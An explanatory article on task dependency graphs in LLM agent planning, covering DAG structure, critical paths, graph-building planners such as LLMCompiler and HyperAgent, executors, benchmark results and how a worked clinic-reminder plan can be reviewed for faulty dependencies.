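# Task dependency graphs in AI agent planning and their use in safety review

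## Plans written as graphs of dependent subtasks

A task dependency graph shows how a large job breaks into smaller tasks and which tasks must wait for others. Engineers have planned construction projects with such graphs since the 1950s, and AI agents now write them too. An agent can finish the graph before it starts any of the work, so a person or a checking program can inspect the plan first.

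In this field, an agent is a language model that acts through tools (searches, code, messages, databases) over several steps. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around a model and its "harness", the software that connects the model to tools, memory and outside information. The model picks an action, receives the result and then picks the next action. A subtask is one unit of work in a plan, carried out by either a single tool call or a whole agent. A dependency is a requirement that one subtask finish before another starts, often because the later one uses the earlier one's output.

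A plan can be drawn as a directed graph in which each subtask is a node and each dependency is an arrow, or edge. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. *Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that task dependency graphs are usually DAGs to avoid dead loops, in which subtasks wait for each other and none can begin. Papers differ on which way the arrows point. *GAP* (2025), a method for planning tool use as a graph, draws each arrow from the subtask that supplies an output to the one that needs it, while *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), on teams of coding agents, draws it the other way round. The arrows below point forward in time, as in *GAP*.

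### The clinic plan

Suppose a clinic asks an agent to remind patients who are overdue for a check-up. The agent splits the job into seven subtasks.

| Subtask | Minutes | Needs | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Export the list of overdue patients | 4 | – | 0 | 4 |
| B. Fetch a public guidance page | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |
| C. Look up contact details | 3 | A | 4 | 7 |
| D. Remove patients who opted out | 2 | C | 7 | 9 |
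| E. Draft the messages | 6 | A, B | 4 | 10 |
| F. Send the messages | 1 | D, E | 10 | 11 |
| G. Write a report | 1 | D, F | 11 | 12 |

E combines the patient list with the advice on the guidance page. F takes its recipients from D and its texts from E, and G reports on who was due a message and what F sent. E, F and G are joins, meaning that each waits for two other subtasks and combines their results. In *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run tools in parallel, a node can run only when all of its dependencies are satisfied, so F cannot start until both D and E are done.

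A subtask's ancestors are all the subtasks that must finish before it can start, including those it depends on indirectly. F has five ancestors, A to E, but depends directly only on D and E. Following the dependencies forwards shows which later subtasks a failure could affect. If E fails, F and G cannot go ahead as planned, but the results of C and D are still valid. *Atomic Task Graph* (2026), a framework for running agent work as a DAG, uses this to repair only the affected part of a plan and keep the rest.

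Repeatedly choosing any subtask whose dependencies are all complete, and crossing it off, puts the plan in a valid order. Only A and B qualify at the start. C qualifies once A is done, and E qualifies once A and B are both done. Two valid orders are A, B, C, D, E, F, G and B, A, E, C, D, F, G. F has to come sixth and G last, and the other five subtasks can go in nine different orders. Without dependencies, the seven subtasks could go in 5,040 orders.

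The plan cannot contain a loop, because each subtask depends only on subtasks with earlier letters. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026), a system that assigns subtasks to different models, requires each subtask in a plan to have a higher number than any subtask it depends on, so the subtasks can be run in the order the model writes them.

A subtask can start once every subtask it depends on has finished, so its earliest finish time is its earliest start time plus its duration. F can start when E finishes at minute 10, and it finishes at minute 11. In the clinic plan, four routes lead from a subtask with no dependencies to the final report. A-E-F-G takes 12 minutes, A-C-D-F-G takes 11, and A-C-D-G and B-E-F-G take 10 each. The longest route, called the critical path, determines the shortest possible running time. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general form.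 If t(o) is the time subtask o takes, the running time T is the largest sum of t(o) along any route from start to finish, while the cost C is the sum of the costs of all subtasks, whether or not they are on the critical path.

One agent working alone would need 4 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 1 = 19 minutes, the total work. Several agents would need at least 12 minutes, because A, E, F and G have to run one after another. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore 19/12, or about 1.6. Two agents are enough to reach it, because no three of these subtasks can run at the same time. The calculation leaves out the time agents spend handing results to each other, and the clinic pays for 19 minutes of work whether it uses one agent or several.

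If drafting takes a minute longer, the whole plan finishes a minute later, but the opt-out check can take a minute longer and the plan will still finish at minute 12. D would finish at minute 10 instead of 9, and F was waiting for E until then anyway. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, call jobs with this kind of slack "floaters".

### Other ways to lay out the same job

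A numbered list, the familiar alternative, commits the clinic's agent to one of the nine valid orders without showing which parts of the order matter. A reader of "1. export, 2. fetch guidance, 3. look up contacts" cannot tell that the first two steps could be swapped but the third must come after the first. If each step waits for the one before, the list is a DAG in the shape of a chain, which *Uno-Orchestra* treats as a degenerate special case, and the job takes the full 19 minutes.

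A tree can show branching but not joining, because every node except the topmost has exactly one parent. E has two, A and B. Work on language models often uses trees for a different purpose. Bei and colleagues describe Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores several lines of reasoning as branches and evaluates them as it goes. Those branches are alternative attempts at one problem, whereas C and E are parts of the same job, and the clinic needs both.

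Many agents choose one step at a time without writing a plan. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ReAct, an influential method from 2022, and the question of whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model searches for Derrickson, reads the result, and only then searches for Wood, although neither search depends on the other. Working this way lets an agent react to whatever it finds, but it leaves a reviewer with nothing to read in advance. Even after the clinic's agent had exported the patient records, there would be no written statement of where the recipients would come from.

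Workflow graphs with branches and loops are the easiest to confuse with a task DAG because the drawings can be identical. In the clinic plan, two arrows leave D, one to F and one to G. In a task DAG every subtask runs, so the filtered list goes to both F and G, and G also waits for F to finish. In a branching workflow, the same arrows could mean a choice between sending the messages if the list still has names on it and going straight to the report if it is empty. Only one route is taken, so the point where the routes meet again must not wait for the other.

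Kim and colleagues compare this to branching in an ordinary program, where the path is settled only while the program runs. They write that a plan can include a simple if-else choice from the start, but that in more complex cases it may be better to replan by sending the intermediate results back to the planner, which writes the graph, and having it produce new subtasks. The executor, which runs the graph, then works from the changed version. Loops depart further from a fixed DAG, which has no arrows leading back to earlier subtasks. Feng and colleagues describe QualityFlow, a program-writing system that checks its intermediate results and can accept them, debug, ask for clarification, or roll back to an earlier point. A fixed DAG also cannot express a subtask that splits into new subtasks during the run, which *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of a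 static graph.

The difference between a task DAG and a branching workflow matters for review as well as execution. A task DAG describes a single set of tasks, all of which run if nothing fails. A workflow with ten yes-or-no choices in a row can run in 1,024 ways, and a fault may occur in only one of them.

### A wrong arrow, and what an arrow can mean

One change to the clinic plan would send messages to patients who told the clinic not to write to them. If F took its recipients from C, the full list of contact details, instead of from D, the list without the people who opted out, an arrow from C to F would replace the arrow from D to F.

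Almost everything calculated above stays the same. The faulty plan is still a DAG, and A to G is still a valid order. The total work is still 19 minutes, and the critical path is still A-E-F-G at 12 minutes. The opt-out check is still in the plan, and with enough agents it finishes at minute 9, before sending starts at minute 10. A log of start and finish times would therefore look the same as one from a correct run. However, D is no longer an ancestor of F, and its filtered list now goes only to the report. If the report compared that list with the record of messages sent, it would expose the mistake, but only after the messages had been sent.

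Making F wait for D again does not fix the plan if F still reads the list from C. An arrow in a dependency graph can stand for several relations, including execution order and data flow. This repair restores only the execution order, but F also needs to read the list from D.

In *GAP*, an arrow between two subtasks means that the later one depends on the output of the earlier one. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), an arrow from u to v means only that v cannot begin until u is complete. Subtasks often have to follow an order even when no data passes between them. Kelley and Walker give the example of two jobs that could technically be done at the same time, but that the planner puts in sequence because one would endanger the other. An approval gate, a node at which work stops until a person allows it to continue, also sets an order without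 passing data, since the next subtask waits for the person's consent but does not use it as an input.

A side-effect dependency arises when a subtask changes something outside the plan that another subtask relies on. Suppose D produced no list but instead deleted the opted-out patients from the clinic's contact database, and F read its recipients from that database. No output would pass from D to F, so a graph of data dependencies alone would have no arrow between them, and an executor could send the messages before deleting those patients' records. *HyperAgent* (2026), a planning method for agents with many tools, addresses this by recording tools' effects as well as their outputs and using arrows in its task DAG to represent either. Side effects also make repeating a subtask risky. Running E twice wastes six minutes, but running F twice sends every patient a second message unless the sending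 tool can recognise a repeated request, for instance by a unique identifier, as *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* recommends.

*GAP* treats two subtasks with no arrow between them as independent, so they can run in parallel. This is safe only if the planner has listed every dependency. *SquidAgent* (2026), which examines when parallel agents are worth using, observes that graphs written by language models typically capture explicit dependencies but overlook implicit ones, such as shared naming conventions or formatting choices. In the clinic plan, for example, C and E run in parallel. If the agent on C identifies patients by telephone number and the agent on E identifies them by record number, both can do their work correctly, but F will have no way to match messages to people.

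### From construction projects to language models

Most of these concepts come from project scheduling. In late 1956 the chemical company DuPont began looking for ways to schedule engineering projects by computer, and Morgan Walker of DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand Univac developed the critical path method. Their main change from usual practice was to separate planning, which determines what jobs must happen and in what order, from scheduling, which puts the jobs on a timetable. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989), in *The origins of CPM*, recall that the first test network, for a small mixing and packaging plant, had 61 jobs. One reactor was too large for the opening on the second floor, so the planners put the roof on after the reactor was in, a dependency that didn't involve materials passing from one job to the next.

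Kelley and Walker at first called the longest chain of jobs the "main chain". The name "critical path" came from the developers of PERT, a similar technique. *Project network models past, present, and future* recounts that a US Navy team produced PERT for the Polaris weapons programme at almost the same time as Kelley and Walker's technique.

In both methods people drew the network by hand. AI planning researchers studied how a program could produce it. Early planners mostly generated a single sequence of actions. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed a structure that fixed the order of two actions only where there was a reason to. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, built on it with NONLIN, a program that generated project networks from descriptions of tasks. NONLIN recognised two reasons for placing one action before another: the first achieves a condition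 that the second needs, or one of them would interfere with an important effect of the other. *Maintaining Project Networks in Automated Artificial Intelligence Planning* describes the plans of such programs as "essentially PERT charts".

In 2023, language models took over the planning. Feng and colleagues trace this development through HuggingGPT and ReWOO to LLMCompiler. HuggingGPT splits a request into subtasks for specialised models and orders them by their dependencies. ReWOO plans its tool calls ahead and uses variables to mark where one call needs the result of another. LLMCompiler, by Kim and colleagues, runs such a plan as a DAG. Tate's program needed someone to write down the conditions and effects of every action in the domain before it could plan, whereas a language model can produce subtasks and their dependencies directly from a request in ordinary language. This saves a great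 deal of labour, but it also leaves out the written description of the domain, which a program could use to check the dependencies.

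## How a language model builds the graph

A language model writes its plan as text, and a program turns the text into a graph. The model receives the user's request, a list of tools and a prompt that specifies the plan's format. In LLMCompiler, for example, the developer describes each tool and the arguments it accepts, and can add a few examples of good plans. For the clinic, the list might have seven tools, one for each subtask.

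### Asking for the whole graph at once

The simplest method is to request the complete graph in a single prompt. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways to split up tasks, includes such a prompt. The model must return a DAG of subtasks in JSON, a text format for structured data. Each subtask must have a unique identifier, a description and a list of the subtasks it depends on. The model must avoid circular dependencies and output only the JSON. The prompt also contains a short example in which a third subtask depends on the first two.

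A correct answer for the clinic would look like this:

```json
{"subtasks": [
  {"id": "A", "description": "Export the list of overdue patients", "dependencies": []},
  {"id": "B", "description": "Fetch a public guidance page", "dependencies": []},
  {"id": "C", "description": "Look up contact details", "dependencies": ["A"]},
  {"id": "D", "description": "Remove patients who opted out", "dependencies": ["C"]},
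  {"id": "E", "description": "Draft the messages", "dependencies": ["A", "B"]},
  {"id": "F", "description": "Send the messages", "dependencies": ["D", "E"]},
  {"id": "G", "description": "Write a report", "dependencies": ["D", "F"]}
]}
```

The faulty plan differs only in that F depends on C and E instead of D and E. In both versions, the dependency field names only the subtasks F waits for. It doesn't specify which list F reads, so whoever carries out F has to work out what to take from each subtask.

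A program then parses the text and checks for missing fields, repeated identifiers and dependencies on subtasks that do not exist. It can also find loops by repeatedly crossing off subtasks whose dependencies are all complete, the same procedure that puts a plan in a valid order. If the model lists D and F as dependencies of each other, the program can cross off A, B, C and E but then gets stuck, because D and F must each come after the other and G must come after both.

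The program can return the error to the model and request a new plan, or it can break the loop by deleting an arrow. Deleting the arrow from F to D restores the correct plan. Deleting the arrow from D to F also produces a valid DAG, which would pass a test for loops, but in that plan the clinic sends the messages before it removes the patients who opted out.

Small models often fail at an earlier step because they do not keep to the required format. Liu and colleagues counted the invalid plans from Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and from versions of the same models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which was built to reason at length. At 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, the ordinary models struggled with the format and the reasoning versions did much better. At 14 billion, the reasoning version produced more invalid plans than the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger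 reasoning may weaken a model's control of format. However, their ordinary models at the two smaller sizes were specialised for mathematics and the largest was a general-purpose model, so the reversal may be due more to specialisation than to size.

Some systems decide first whether a request needs a graph at all. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, a framework for running agents on small models, give each request a complexity score from 0 to 10:

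score = 0.15 × length + 0.25 × requirements + 0.20 × domains + 0.20 × tools + 0.20 × reasoning

All five factors come from the wording of the request. For instance, the requirements factor counts questions, conjunctions, numbered items and semicolons, while the reasoning factor depends on words such as "list" or "analyse". If the score is below 7, one agent handles the request step by step without a graph.

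"Send check-up reminders to overdue patients" has six words and no conjunctions, so it gets 2 for length and 0 for requirements. Even with the other three factors at their maximums of 10, 10 and 9, the score would be only 6.1. A clinic that phrased its request this briefly would get no plan to review, although the job still involves all seven subtasks.

For higher scores, EffGen chooses among four arrangements, each with its own prompt: independent subtasks, a chain, a mixture of the two, or a manager that assigns work to specialised agents. The model identifies the subtasks, estimates their complexity, determines their dependencies and labels each subtask with a specialism, such as research or data. The clinic plan needs the mixture, which EffGen reserves for scores above 8.5. If EffGen chose independent subtasks instead, the plan would have no arrows.

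### Placeholders for results that do not exist yet

LLMCompiler (2023) records dependencies in the subtasks themselves, not in a separate field. Its planner writes each subtask as a tool call. Where a call needs the result of an earlier subtask, the planner puts a dollar sign and that subtask's number. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner writes two searches and a calculation that takes `$1` and `$2` as inputs. When the searches finish, a simple program replaces these placeholders with the two market values.

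In this style, the clinic plan has seven lines:

```
1. export_overdue()
2. fetch_guidance()
3. look_up_contacts($1)
4. remove_opted_out($3)
5. draft_messages($1, $2)
6. send_messages($4, $5)
7. write_report($4, $6)
```

The faulty plan has `$3` instead of `$4` in line 6. The difference is still a single character, but now it shows both what F reads and what F waits for. Placeholders also prevent F from waiting for D while reading from C, because the same reference supplies the data and creates the dependency. They do not help when one subtask must follow another without using its output.

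The planner's instructions also affect how much a reviewer can learn from the plan. The planner must use only the tools on its list, respect their input and output types, number its calls in increasing order, and allow as many calls as possible to run in parallel. The parallelism rule creates a risk that the planner will leave out a necessary dependency, since doing so makes a plan look more parallel. Another rule forbids comments, so the reviewer sees the calls without the reasons for them.

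Every plan ends with a call that either combines the results into an answer or signals that the planner needs some results before it can continue, in which case the reader has only the first part of the plan. Kim and colleagues also describe a faster mode in which execution begins while the planner is still writing the plan. A reviewer who wanted to see the whole plan before any work started would have to turn that mode off.

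### Choosing tools that fit together

A planner that can describe any subtask may describe one that no tool can carry out. One solution is to make it choose from a fixed pool. Liu and colleagues write that a predefined set of subtasks gives more control and stability, but someone has to draw up the set. HuggingGPT's pool was the models on the Hugging Face website.

Later planners stored the tool pool itself as a graph, linking tools that can follow one another. *HyperAgent* cites GNN4TaskPlan, which selects subtasks that fit together using a graph neural network, a network that computes over nodes and their connections. Such tool graphs usually record that one tool depends on another but not which output supplies which input, a detail that HyperAgent, from August 2026, adds.

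HyperAgent represents its tools as a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join more than two nodes. Each tool is a link from all the inputs it requires to all the outputs it produces, because a tool cannot run with only some of its inputs. The connections between outputs and inputs come from an existing collection that experts annotated. Some tools change something without returning data. For these, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposes preconditions and effects from their documentation, and human annotators check them.

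The model first lists the operations, values and results involved in a request. A program finds tools whose descriptions are similar to the items on this list. It then looks for tools that could supply the inputs of the tools already found, and repeats this up to a set number of steps. It ranks each candidate by multiplying the strength of the connection by the similarity between the tool's description and the requested operations. The model receives the selected tools and connections as text and writes the task DAG. For each subtask, it gives a goal, the expected outputs or effects, and a few candidate tools. It bases the data and effect dependencies on the recorded connections.

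In the clinic plan, the sending step needs recipients and texts. E supplies the texts, but C and D both produce lists of contact details that could serve as the recipients. Matching inputs to outputs therefore allows the faulty plan as well as the correct one. To exclude the faulty plan, someone would have to record "opted-out patients removed" as a precondition for sending. HyperAgent can represent such a condition, but it takes its preconditions from tool documentation, and the documentation for a general messaging tool is unlikely to mention a clinic's opt-out list.

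Working backwards helps find tools that the request does not mention. For example, the clinic's request does not mention looking up contact details, but the sending tool needs them. *HyperAgent* tests this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated consumer apps such as email and payments. With a limit of 20 tools, its search was better at finding the tools used in the official solutions than a search based on similarity alone. Removing the tool graph from the planner's prompt also lowered the task completion rate.

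The size of the overall improvement is harder to judge because the published scores conflict. In a comparison across language models, HyperAgent with GPT-4o completed 63.1% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, while a rival that plans first and then acts step by step completed 44.6%, a gap of 18.5 percentage points. In a second comparison, also with GPT-4o, HyperAgent scored 67.1% and the same rival 63.1%, a gap of only 4 points.

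### Splitting subtasks into smaller ones

*Atomic Task Graph* starts with a coarse graph and repeatedly replaces nodes with smaller graphs until every node is a single tool call. In one example, a user asks for a check of tomorrow's weather in Beijing and for travel advice. The first graph has three nodes: get the weather, decide what the traveller needs, and write the advice. Further splitting produces a call to a weather service, a step that extracts the relevant features of the forecast, and separate judgements about umbrellas and clothing.

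Each smaller graph must take the same outside inputs as the node it replaces and produce a compatible output, so the rest of the plan can stay as it is. The model receives only the context directly relevant to the node it is splitting. The system saves every intermediate version of the graph so it can trace a later failure to the split that introduced it.

*ROMA* (2026) describes a similar procedure. One component decides whether a task is small enough to carry out directly. If it isn't, a planner turns it into a DAG of subtasks that should cover the whole task without overlapping, and the system repeats the process for each subtask. It then combines the results from the bottom up into an answer to the original task.

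This method gives a reviewer a short version of the plan to read first, but the short version can hide a fault. Suppose the clinic plan starts with four nodes: gather information, prepare the recipient list, draft the messages, and send and report. The second node contains C and D. Its smaller graph could return the full list from C instead of the filtered list from D. Either list would work in the rest of the plan, and the four-node version would look the same. The model might also omit D if the context for that node did not include the clinic's opt-out rule.

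The graph may also change after the model has built it. Feng and colleagues describe two systems, TDAG and Flow, that keep refining how the task is split as results come in during execution. A person who reads such a graph at the start sees only its first version.

### Scoring a graph against a reference

Researchers can measure a planner's accuracy by comparing its graph with a reference graph that they accept as correct. TaskBench and WorFBench, two benchmarks for language models, make comparisons of this kind. For nodes, precision is the share of the plan's nodes that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's nodes that appear in the plan. The same definitions apply to edges. The F1 score combines the two:

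F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The correct clinic plan has seven nodes and eight edges. The faulty plan has the same seven nodes, so its node precision, recall and F1 are all 1. It also has eight edges, seven of which are in the correct plan, so its edge precision, recall and F1 are all 7/8, or 0.875. The table compares this fault with other changes to the plan.

| Change to the clinic plan | Node F1 | Edge precision | Edge recall | Edge F1 | Consequence |
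|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F takes recipients from C, not D | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Patients who opted out receive messages |
| G takes its list from C, not D | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | The report lists too many patients as due a message |
| E also waits for D | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.94 | The job takes 17 minutes, not 12 |
| One subtask does the work of C and D | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 | The right patients receive messages |

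The first two rows have identical scores, although one fault reaches patients and the other affects only a report. The merged plan in the last row works, but it has by far the lowest scores because the combined subtask matches neither C nor D in the reference. A high average F1 means that a model's plans resemble the reference plans, but the remaining differences may still be harmful.

Many studies score the final result instead, which can hide errors in the graph. Liu and colleagues tested nine pairings of planner and executor on competition mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. A larger executor improved accuracy much more than a larger planner did, and they recommend pairing a strong executor with a planner that can follow basic instructions. This makes sense for mathematics, where a capable executor can correct a poorly divided task as it works. The advice would be risky in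 the clinic, where the executor cannot take back a sent message.

*Atomic Task Graph* gives a rough indication of how often plans go wrong. Before execution, the model reasons through the plan and flags likely failures. Mistral-7B, a small open model, flagged 24.6% of plans for household tasks, 18.9% for online shopping and 27.4% for science experiments. More than 74% of the flags were correct in most settings. At that rate, about 18 in every 100 household plans had a real fault, in addition to any that the model missed. These figures may not apply to the much stronger models of 2026.

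### Which errors a reader can see

A missing dependency is the hardest error to spot, because the reader has to notice something that is not there. Suppose E reads the guidance page from a shared folder and the planner omits the arrow from B to E. E still waits for A until minute 4, and B normally finishes at minute 2, so the plan fails only if the page loads so slowly that B finishes after minute 4. A reader can find the gap by asking where each subtask gets everything it needs, but has to know what drafting a message requires. The error in the faulty clinic plan is easier to spot, because the filtered list goes only to the report and it would be odd to filter recipients after choosing whom to write to.

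Needless dependencies are easier to find. If E waits for D, a reader can see that D contributes nothing to the drafts. A needless dependency usually just delays the work, but an arrow that also carries data would give the drafting agent contact details it doesn't need. However, deleting an arrow because it carries no data can be a mistake if the arrow keeps two actions in a safe order.

An invented subtask may call for a tool that does not exist, which a program can catch by checking the tool's name against the list. Such inventions are common when small models act step by step. On the household tasks in *Atomic Task Graph*, 42.86% of runs with ReAct included an invalid or made-up action, compared with 12.14% of runs with Atomic Task Graph. An invented subtask can also use a real tool for something nobody requested, such as changing each patient's next appointment. The name check would miss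 this, but a reader can catch it by comparing the plan with the request.

A reader can also see when a subtask is too coarse, but not what it contains. If the whole plan is "prepare and send the reminders", a reader can tell that it covers several actions but not whether the opt-out check comes before sending. A plan that is too fine shows each action but makes errors hard to find. If the clinic has 200 overdue patients and the planner writes separate versions of C, D, E and F for each of them, the plan grows to 803 subtasks and 1,600 arrows. One wrong arrow could cause a message to be sent to a patient who had opted out. The plan's edge F1 would still be above 0.999, and a reader would have to find that arrow among 1,599 correct ones.

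## How the graph is run, and what it gains or costs

Once a planner has written the graph, an ordinary program can run it. In LLMCompiler, Kim and colleagues use a simple queue to decide which subtask starts next, with no language model involved.

### The executor's loop

For every subtask, the executor keeps a count of the dependencies that have not finished. It then repeats five steps:

1. Start every subtask whose count is zero, as long as an agent is free to do it.
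2. When a subtask finishes, save its result and pass it to the subtasks that need it.
3. Lower the count of each subtask that was waiting for it by one.
4. If a subtask fails, run it again up to a set number of times, then ask the planner to change the plan.
5. Stop when every subtask is done, or when nothing is running and nothing can start.

With two agents, the clinic plan runs as follows.

| Minute | Finishes | Starts | Still waiting, with number of unfinished dependencies |
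|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A, B | C 1, D 1, E 2, F 2, G 2 |
| 2 | B | – | C 1, D 1, E 1, F 2, G 2 |
| 4 | A | C, E | D 1, F 2, G 2 |
| 7 | C | D | F 2, G 2 |
| 9 | D | – | F 1, G 1 |
| 10 | E | F | G 1 |
| 11 | F | G | – |
| 12 | G | – | – |

The executor runs the faulty plan just as smoothly, because no step in the loop tests whether F is waiting for the right subtasks. F's count drops when C finishes at minute 7 and again when E finishes at minute 10. With only one agent, the fault can become visible in the log. If the executor runs A, B, E and C first, D and F are then both ready, and it may send the messages before it starts the opt-out check.

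Executors usually limit how many subtasks run at once. EffGen limits independent subtasks this way, and Srivastava and colleagues put the overhead of starting the agents, passing them context and collecting their results at about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. If one agent fails, EffGen records the failure, lets the others continue and returns an error in place of the missing result. The step that combines the results has to check for these errors, or it will treat an incomplete set as complete.

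Some executors work in layers and start the next layer only when everything in the current one has finished. In the clinic plan, D would have to wait for E as well as C, and the job would take 14 minutes instead of 12. The coding system in *When Parallelism Pays Off* avoids this delay by releasing each file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. Layers do help with review, because nothing is running between one layer and the next, so someone can inspect the results so far.

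### Speed and cost against working step by step

Claims that graphs save time usually start from LLMCompiler's results from 2023 and 2024. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT models of that period to compare LLMCompiler with ReAct, which chooses one step at a time. The HotpotQA questions needed two independent searches, and the film recommendation tasks needed eight. Kim and colleagues also wrote their own test, ParallelQA, with 113 questions in which calculations depend on earlier searches.

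| Benchmark | Method | Seconds per question | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ReAct | 7.12 | $5.00 | 62.5% |
| HotpotQA | LLMCompiler | 3.95 | $1.47 | 62.0% |
| Film recommendation | ReAct | 20.47 | $20.46 | 72.5% |
| Film recommendation | LLMCompiler | 5.47 | $3.04 | 77.1% |
| ParallelQA | ReAct | 35.90 | $480 | 89.1% |
| ParallelQA | LLMCompiler | 16.69 | $103 | 89.4% |

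Running eight searches at once made the film task only 3.7 times faster, because the model still has to write the plan and the final answer. The lower cost comes from calling the model less often. ReAct calls the model after every search and sends it the growing history each time, which took about 20,000 input tokens per film question (tokens are the pieces of text providers charge for). LLMCompiler plans the searches together and needed about 2,800.

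With GPT-3.5 on WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler took 10.5 seconds per purchase and ReAct took 6.0. But LLMCompiler bought the right item in 48.2% of cases, against 19.8% for ReAct, because it looked at all ten items in the search results while ReAct tended to choose one too early. The widely quoted speed-up of 101.7 times on this benchmark is relative to LATS, which searches through many possible sequences of actions and takes almost 18 minutes per purchase.

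OpenAI released a similar feature, parallel function calling, in late 2023. It can request several tool calls at once, but according to Kim and colleagues, it plans only the calls that can run immediately. On ParallelQA it took 19.3 seconds per question and cost $260 per 1,000 questions. Both figures fall between those for ReAct and LLMCompiler. As with ReAct, a reviewer could not read the whole plan in advance.

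Later work aims to save tokens by giving each agent less information. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Task-Decoupled Planning, in which one component splits a job into a DAG, and a planner and an executor then handle each subtask separately. They are given the subtask's description, the results of the subtasks it depends on and the record of their own actions so far. The agent drafting the clinic's messages would get the patient list and the guidance page, but not the search for contact details.

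Li and colleagues report that the method uses up to 82% fewer tokens than Plan-and-Act, which revises a plan for the whole job when something goes wrong. The figure covers only output tokens on 100 HotpotQA questions. Average output fell from about 9,900 tokens to 1,747 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from about 7,600 to 1,362 with GPT-4o. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple experiments, the reduction was between 70% and 75%.

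The token comparison leaves out ReAct, which was the stronger baseline on accuracy. Task-Decoupled Planning answered 73% of the HotpotQA questions correctly with DeepSeek and 69% with GPT-4o, while ReAct answered 72% and 73%. With only 100 questions, differences of this size could be due to chance. Task-Decoupled Planning also had the best average score on 120 travel-planning tasks, but that average includes partial credit. Only one of its 120 plans met every requirement with DeepSeek, and none did with GPT-4o.

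These systems differ in several ways from the systems they were compared with, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the graph. Liu and colleagues come closer by comparing a DAG plan with a linear plan that otherwise works in much the same way. They also tested ReAct and two methods that use a single model call. All five methods used GPT-4o-mini without tools. The DAG plan had the highest average score, 69.4, against 67.8 for the linear plan. It did better on writing and on questions about text but worse on mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the previous one.

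That average counts the same writing task twice, once with five trivia questions to work into a story and once with ten. Counting it once cuts the DAG plan's lead from 1.6 points to 0.8. The DAG plan also used about four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. When Liu and colleagues built a system to choose a method for each question, it ended up using a single-call method about 85% of the time.

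### Jobs that divide and jobs that do not

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams, covering 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The single agent had a step budget matching that of the teams. In independent teams, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams have a lead agent, decentralised teams debate among themselves, and hybrid teams do both. These arrangements describe which agents communicate, not which subtasks must wait for others, but the results depended heavily on whether the work could be divided.

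On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations. On PlanCraft, which involves making objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

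Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. The study included models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models pass 45% on more tasks, so teams should help on fewer tasks if the pattern holds. Later evidence is mixed. In *WybeCoder* (2026), which tested agents on writing formally verified programs, splitting the work into subgoals clearly beat a sequential agent with Gemini 3 but did worse with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models.

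The graph gives an upper limit on the time a team can save. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer screens, divides the total number of steps by the number on the critical path. The result is about 1.1 for serial tasks and 2.2 to 2.3 for tasks that can be split. The clinic plan falls in between, at 19/12, or about 1.6.

Handing work over uses up some of that saving. *When Parallelism Pays Off* scores a way of sharing out the work as

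T = W + α × C

where W is the time along the critical path once each agent has its share, C is the total cost of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and α sets how heavily that cost counts. Suppose one agent takes A, E, F and G in the clinic plan and another takes B, C and D. W is 12 minutes, and four of the eight arrows cross between agents. If each crossing costs h minutes, the total is 12 + 4h, compared with 19 minutes for one agent. Two agents are worth using only if a handover takes less than 1.75 minutes. This is slightly harsh on the team, because the formula also charges for handovers that delay nothing, such as passing on the guidance page while E is still waiting for the patient list.

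*SquidAgent* applies a stricter test to each layer of the graph. It divides the total size of the layer's subtasks by the size of the largest one plus the overhead of agreeing on shared conventions, and runs the layer in parallel only if the ratio is above 1.9. In minutes, the ratio is at most 1.5 both for A and B (6/4) and for C and E (9/6), so SquidAgent would run the whole clinic plan in sequence, taking 19 minutes. SquidAgent actually measures size in predicted output tokens, because models are poor at predicting how long their work will take. Over 59 subtasks, predicted and actual token counts had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.16 for time. Tokens are a poor guide for the clinic plan, though, because much of its time is spent waiting for databases.

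In four of SquidAgent's test tasks, running every eligible layer in parallel produced 32% less finished text per second than deciding for each layer whether to run it in parallel. Across nine tasks, SquidAgent was on average 2.6 times faster than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, with almost the same quality score. SquidAgent's developers wrote these tasks, and a language model graded the work.

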